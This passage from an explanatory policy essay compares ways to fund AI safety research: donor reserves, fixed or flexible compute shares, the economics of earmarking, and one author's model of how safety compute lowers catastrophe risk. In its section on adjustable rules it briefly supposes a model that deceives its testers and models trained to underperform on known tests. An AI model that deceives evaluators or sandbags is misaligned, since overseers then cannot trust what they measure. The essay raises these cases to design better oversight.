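which means p below about 3.8 percent. If a donor expects AI shares to return 50 percent a year, the limit rises to 33 percent, which helps explain why some people who take AI risk very seriously still hold on to their shares.

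The calculation assumes that money can buy equally good research this year and next. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because so few people can evaluate grants. Hiring and training more grantmakers is therefore one of the better uses of money now.

A donor can spend quickly and still keep a reserve in case the market crashes. Three years of the field's 2026 budget would be $5.4 billion, less than 5 percent of what Anthropic's co-founders have pledged. If the co-founders sold that much stock once they were free to, put the money in short-term government bonds and restricted it to safety research, grantees would have three years to find other donors after a collapse in AI shares.

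## Fixed percentages compared with flexible rules

A fixed percentage is easier to check than most other ways of reserving money or compute. Once an auditor has established the total it applies to, anyone can work out what safety research should have received, and a manager who wants to give it less has to break the rule or tamper with the definitions. But whoever sets the percentage has to choose it before knowing which research will work, how dangerous the next models will be or how many people could use the chips. People can adjust a flexible rule as they learn more, but every adjustment also gives opponents a chance to weaken it.

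### When the base doubles or halves

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and reserves 10 for safety research. It could define the reserve as 10 percent of its compute, as a fixed 10 units, or as 10 percent with a minimum of 8 units.

| Rule | Total of 100 units | Total doubles to 200 | Total halves to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Fixed 10 units | 10 | 10 (5% of the total) | 10 (20% of the total) |
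| 10 percent, but at least 8 units | 10 | 20 | 8 (16% of the total) |

A fixed percentage keeps pace with the company's growth, but if a downturn halves the company's compute, the safety team's compute is halved too, perhaps in the middle of a long experiment. A fixed amount of compute protects the team in a downturn but soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing company. It also takes its largest share of the total when other teams are shortest of chips, so managers will most want to repeal it then.

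Adding a floor to the percentage avoids most of these problems at low cost. When the laboratory's budget shrinks to 50 units, the floor gives safety research 8 units instead of 5 (60 percent more) and leaves the rest of the laboratory with 42 instead of 45 (7 percent less).

A law can also soften the effect of a downturn by basing the percentage on a multi-year average, as Taiwan does for education. Averaging suits tax revenue, which changes slowly, but not compute, which can grow quickly. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, from 1 to 4 to 16 units, the three-year average is 7, and 10 percent of that average is only 4.4 percent of the company's current compute.

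### When it helps to bind future budgets

A government earmarks a tax when it reserves the revenue for one purpose. Bös (1999), in *Earmarked Taxation*, explains the traditional theoretical case against it. If a single well-informed planner sets all taxes and spending, an earmark only takes away options, so it cannot improve the result.

Bös traces the modern theory to Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963), which replaced the planner with separate decision-makers. An authority fixes each of two public services' share of the budget, and the median voter then chooses the budget's size. Suppose that voter wants £60 of roads and £20 of research, but the authority has fixed the split at nine to one in favour of roads. To get £20 of research, the voter would have to pay for £180 of roads. With a separate tax for each service, the voter can choose both amounts.

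Bös objects that in practice one minister collects the tax, another spends it, and each knows things that parliament does not. In Bös's model, earmarking is therefore a good choice less often than in the traditional theory. A parliament that wants votes also earmarks more readily than one that wants to maximise welfare, and it accepts inefficiently high costs in return.

The argument most relevant to AI safety funding concerns changes of government. *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes* (Brett and Keen, 2000) considers a politician who cares about the environment but may lose power to one who does not. Earmarking is inefficient, but it stops the successor from spending the revenue on things the first politician considers a waste. Politically weak environmentalists are therefore the most likely to earmark. Earmarking also lets them set a higher tax than they otherwise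 would, though still below the full cost of the pollution.

A simplified version of this trade-off is that an earmark is worth having if

p × q × D > c

An earmark is worthwhile if the value it can be expected to protect exceeds the cost of not being able to adjust the budget. The expected value is the chance that a successor would divert the money, multiplied by the chance that the earmark would prevent it and by the value that would be lost. Suppose a successor has a 40 percent chance of wanting to divert a research budget, which would destroy £60 million of value. An earmark that holds three times out of four is worth £18 million, so it is worthwhile if inflexibility costs £10 million. If it would hold only 30 percent of the time, its value falls to £7.2 million and it does more harm than good, because it restricts friendly governments without stopping many hostile ones.

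Even a government that stays in power may later want to abandon its own plan. Marsiliani and Renstrom (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, model this problem over two periods and find that earmarking cannot fully achieve what a binding commitment would.

Glazer and Proost (2007), in *Earmarking*, call it a puzzle that later governments respect earmarks. They suggest that earmarks may instead be useful because joining two policies can show whether an agency is competent. Suppose half of agencies are good, and that good agencies produce good policies 80 percent of the time, while bad agencies do so 20 percent of the time. A legislature that cannot judge a research programme would give it a 50 percent chance of being good. If the same agency has just done well at something the legislature can judge, such as testing released models, the chance rises to 68 percent. This is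 an argument for giving a safety institute some visible work as well as research whose results take years.

Ergas concludes in *New policies create a new politics* that most empirical studies find earmarking does more harm than good. European governments, for example, earmarked road charges for public transport and often spent the money on projects with very low returns. A set-aside for safety research would risk similar waste if the law forced agencies to spend the money even when they lacked good proposals.

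### A model of 18 months of AI development

Gan examines a similar trade-off for compute inside one AI company. The model starts when AI can automate the coding in AI research and ends when AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, while total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

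Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is how much a model of capability F speeds up research. The speedup φ(F) rises tenfold over the period. The pace depends on the square root of x, so halving x cuts the pace by only 29 percent and would delay the end of the period by about four months.

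Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month it grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is the safety share. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

The danger at any moment is

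hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the risk of spending a month with a model of capability F, and k(F) is the risk of moving on to a stronger one. Slower progress adds months of the first risk but doesn't change the total of the second. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, S, halves both risks. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

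Gan then limits how much customers may lose. In the main case, they can lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The value of these services rises with the square root of the customers' share, so a constant cut leaves them with

45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

of compute. If capability research keeps its 50 percent, safety research can have 14.8 percent. A second limit says that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company.

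### Why the model favours early spending

With capability research fixed at 50 percent, Gan compares several ways of using what customers give up.

| Rule | Safety share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | Low at first, rising to 45% | 51.0% |

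Moving from a constant share to two stages lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points, and adding ten more stages lowers it by only about one more point. A law could get most of the benefit from a schedule that changes the share once.

Under the two-stage rule, early spending lasts until around month 12 in Gan's equations, because the rule switches when capability is 30 percent of the way to the end and progress is very slow at first. Three quarters of the full-speed danger comes in the second half of capability growth, which lasts only about three months. A company that waited for clear signs of danger would have very little time left to learn anything.

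The services customers give up for safety work are also worth less early on, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

This result comes partly from the model's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. A constant share adds the same knowledge every month, even as the company's compute grows eightfold. A fixed number of chips that made up 14.8 percent of compute at the start would make up less than 2 percent at the end, so the company would learn less from them each month. The assumption therefore favours percentages over fixed amounts. If more chips allow more learning, the case for early spending is weaker, although knowledge gained early still protects against more of the danger than knowledge gained later.

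### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute for safety from capability research reduces the total hazard more than taking it from customers, because it delays dangerous models. At the constant 14.8 percent share, another percentage point of safety compute reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research.

But customers lose something in both cases. If the safety set-aside comes out of capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan measures these losses in units of service. At full speed, customers would receive about 31 units over the 18 months.

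| Source of one more point of safety compute | Fall in total hazard | Cost to customers | Fall in hazard per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the chips it later frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

So in the baseline, customers should pay if they can use the freed chips, and capability research should pay as well if they cannot.

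The answer also depends on capability research's current share of compute. Taking one percentage point from a 50 percent share removes a fiftieth of the research compute and delays the end by 0.11 months. Taking it from a 65 percent share removes less than a sixtieth and delays the end by 0.09 months. Above a share of about 64 percent, taking compute from capability research therefore causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if customers can use every freed chip. Below 42 percent, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss, even if they can use none.

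Real companies are on both sides of the 64 percent line. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and around 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. A law that permanently fixed the source of safety compute could therefore be wrong within a year.

The value customers place on extra service matters even more. If that value falls faster than the square root implies, as Gan notes short-run estimates of demand for AI services suggest, capability research should contribute even in the baseline. Taking from capability research also does less harm than taking from customers once customers' permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent. These results make it hard to defend a rule that protects capability research and takes everything from customers.

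### Committing before anyone knows what works

Gan also tests, across 13 scenarios, how much a regulator loses by choosing a constant share before finding out how safety research works. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as expected, or loses much of its value as models get stronger. In others, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety research also speeds up capability.

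In the ten cases without that last effect, and with customers' losses limited to 11.5 percent, the chosen rule is never more than 0.15 percentage points worse than the best constant share a regulator could pick if it knew how productive safety research was. This is because the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each share, and the productivity of safety research hardly changes which share within the limit is best.

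Suppose safety research spills over into capability, so that each chip used for safety research contributes a fifth as much to capability as a chip used for capability research. More safety research then brings better models sooner, which makes up for some of what customers lose. The regulator's early commitment to a fixed share of 14.5 percent is still far better than full speed, but it is too small. It leaves a 58.7 percent chance of catastrophe, while a regulator who had known about the spillover could have required more safety research and lowered that chance to about 53.2 percent.

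In this model, planning to change the share partway through is worth much more than waiting for information about which methods work. That helps the case for a binding rule, because a legislature can write a schedule into law without giving managers any discretion. An important limitation is that the test compares only constant shares, so it does not show how much a regulator could gain by starting with one share and revising it as evidence came in.

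A fixed share for safety research can perform well under uncertainty and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the fixed share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

### The limits of the model

The hazard functions h and k are assumptions, which Gan chose so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. The constant share would leave a risk of 62.9 percent if the pause cut the risk to 50 percent instead, and 51.7 percent if the pause cut it to 30 percent. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk, the constant share would lower it to 6.3 percent. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the percentages are useful for comparing rules within the model but not as forecasts.

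The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control can help align its successors. When Gan instead lets the danger continue from its final level and fall only as knowledge grows, the constant share leaves a risk of more than 99 percent.

Gan states several other limits. The model measures services to customers with an index, not in revenue, so it does not show who bears the financial cost. It covers one company with no motives of its own, and its rival does not react. Total compute grows at the same rate under every rule, although in practice a company that earned less from customers might buy fewer chips. The search covered only fairly simple rules, so better ones may exist. The model also does not compare compute shares with a direct limit on risk.

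### Objections to quotas

A company required to use 25% of its compute for safety research may pad the total with low-value work, which audits and compulsory publication would not prevent. One remedy is to let the safety team save any entitlement it doesn't use. A team owed 10 units a quarter that can use only 7 well could claim 13 the next quarter. The law would need to cap the savings at perhaps six months' worth, or a company could keep promising to deliver the compute later. Ergas also warns that reserving money for one programme gives it a monopoly over that money and less reason to be efficient. Letting outside researchers compete for part of the reserved compute would reduce this problem.

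A required minimum can also become a maximum in practice. The US genome programme has kept its ethics research just above the required 5 percent. How much this matters depends on what spending would have been without the rule. If two companies would have spent 2 and 8 percent on safety, and both come to treat a 5 percent minimum as the normal amount, the first spends 3 percentage points more and the second 3 points less. The minimum still raises spending at the company most likely to neglect safety. Publishing what the safety team asked for alongside what it received would make it harder for the other company to use the legal minimum as an excuse for spending less. Raising each company's minimum to match its past spending would probably backfire, because managers would avoid spending generously in one year if they had to match it every year afterwards.

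The shortage of researchers is a more serious problem. Writing about climate research, Ergas argues that the supply of scientists responds slowly to funding, so a sudden increase mostly raises their pay and draws them away from other fields. If a budget rises by 50 percent and the number of researchers by 10 percent, each researcher costs 36 percent more. Ergas also cites studies finding that research projects earmarked by US legislators produced more publications but relatively few citations.

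This objection is weaker for AI safety than for climate research. Much of the proposed set-aside is compute, which existing researchers can use without a pay rise. Some of the people whom higher pay would attract now work on capability research, so moving them would both add safety researchers and reduce the number working on capabilities. The objection still applies to cash grants and is a good reason to phase those in over several years.

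Other critics worry that a protected budget will cut safety researchers off from the teams that build products. Researchers with their own chips and managers may find problems that never reach the people who decide on releases, and product engineers may conclude that safety is somebody else's job. But Glazer and Proost cite work showing that an agency with several missions can become less accountable and make less effort, which is a reason to keep safety research as a distinct task. A company can get most of the benefits of both integration and separation by placing safety researchers in product teams while the head of safety controls their compute. The set-aside should also not replace the product teams' own duties, so a company should not be able to count routine testing before a release towards its research minimum.

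### Rules that adjust

Alternatives to a fixed share differ in how quickly they adjust funding after bad news, such as evaluators discovering that a company's new model deceives its testers.

| Rule | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Fixed share | Nothing changes unless the legislature amends the law |
| Share that rises at a capability threshold | Nothing changes unless the model also scores above the threshold |
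| Floor with a yearly review in December | The share may rise nine months later |
| Limit on risk | The company must reduce the danger or stop, if the assessors agree that the risk is now too high |

**Capability thresholds.** A law can set a higher share in advance that takes effect when AI reaches a capability threshold, so no one has to approve the increase. ptd, for example, calls for 25 percent by 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies might train their models to do badly on known tests or keep their best models from testers, so Lifland and colleagues suggest using some private tests and giving outsiders access to internal models.

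Gan's results suggest different timing from most threshold proposals. In the model, the safety share should be highest at the start of the dangerous period and then fall relative to the customers' share, while ptd wants it to keep rising with capability. The two are compatible if the first threshold comes at or before the point where AI can automate the coding in AI research. Writing a later fall into law would be riskier, because it assumes the danger is nearly over. It would also be a mistake if stronger models made safety research much more productive. Gan finds that the best safety share would rise relative to the customers' share only if this productivity more than tripled over the period, which seems possible if AI systems do much of the research.

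IFP's plan, which also takes effect only once a threshold is reached, would let a company respond by serving more customers. That might slow the danger without adding any safety research, so the plan would need a separate minimum for that research.

**Scheduled reviews** can take account of things that no threshold anticipated, such as idle chips or a promising new method, but their frequency matters. Parties to the ozone treaty review its fund every three years, while the whole period in Gan's model lasts only 18 months. Even a yearly review would leave the share unchanged while the company's compute quadrupled. A quarterly review would keep up better, but would give the company four chances a year to lobby for a lower share.

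The law could reduce that danger by making increases easier than cuts. An independent body might be able to raise the share immediately, while a cut would require published reasons and six months' notice. No cut could take the share below a floor set in the law. If a review is missed, the existing share should continue. These rules would sometimes keep too much compute in safety research for a few months, but that is probably a smaller mistake than cutting it too early.

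Lifland and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month. Under a limit like this, companies might agree to use AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. A compute minimum gives them no reason to do that. A risk limit could also let companies move faster when they had strong evidence that a new model was safe.

A monthly limit can sound stricter than it is. A company that stayed exactly at 1 percent for 18 months would accumulate a risk of

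1 − 0.99^18 = 16.5%

The larger difficulty is that assessors can disagree widely. If one estimates a model's risk at 0.5 percent a month and another at 2 percent, the company complies under the first estimate but must stop under the second. A company allowed to choose its assessor would pick the one with the lower estimate, and a government that disliked the company could pick the other.

A limit on risk would also work better alongside a protected research budget. Current methods do not let assessors reliably tell a 0.5 percent risk from a 2 percent one, and developing better methods is itself safety research. A company would have little reason to pay for that research if the likely result was a higher estimate of its own risk.
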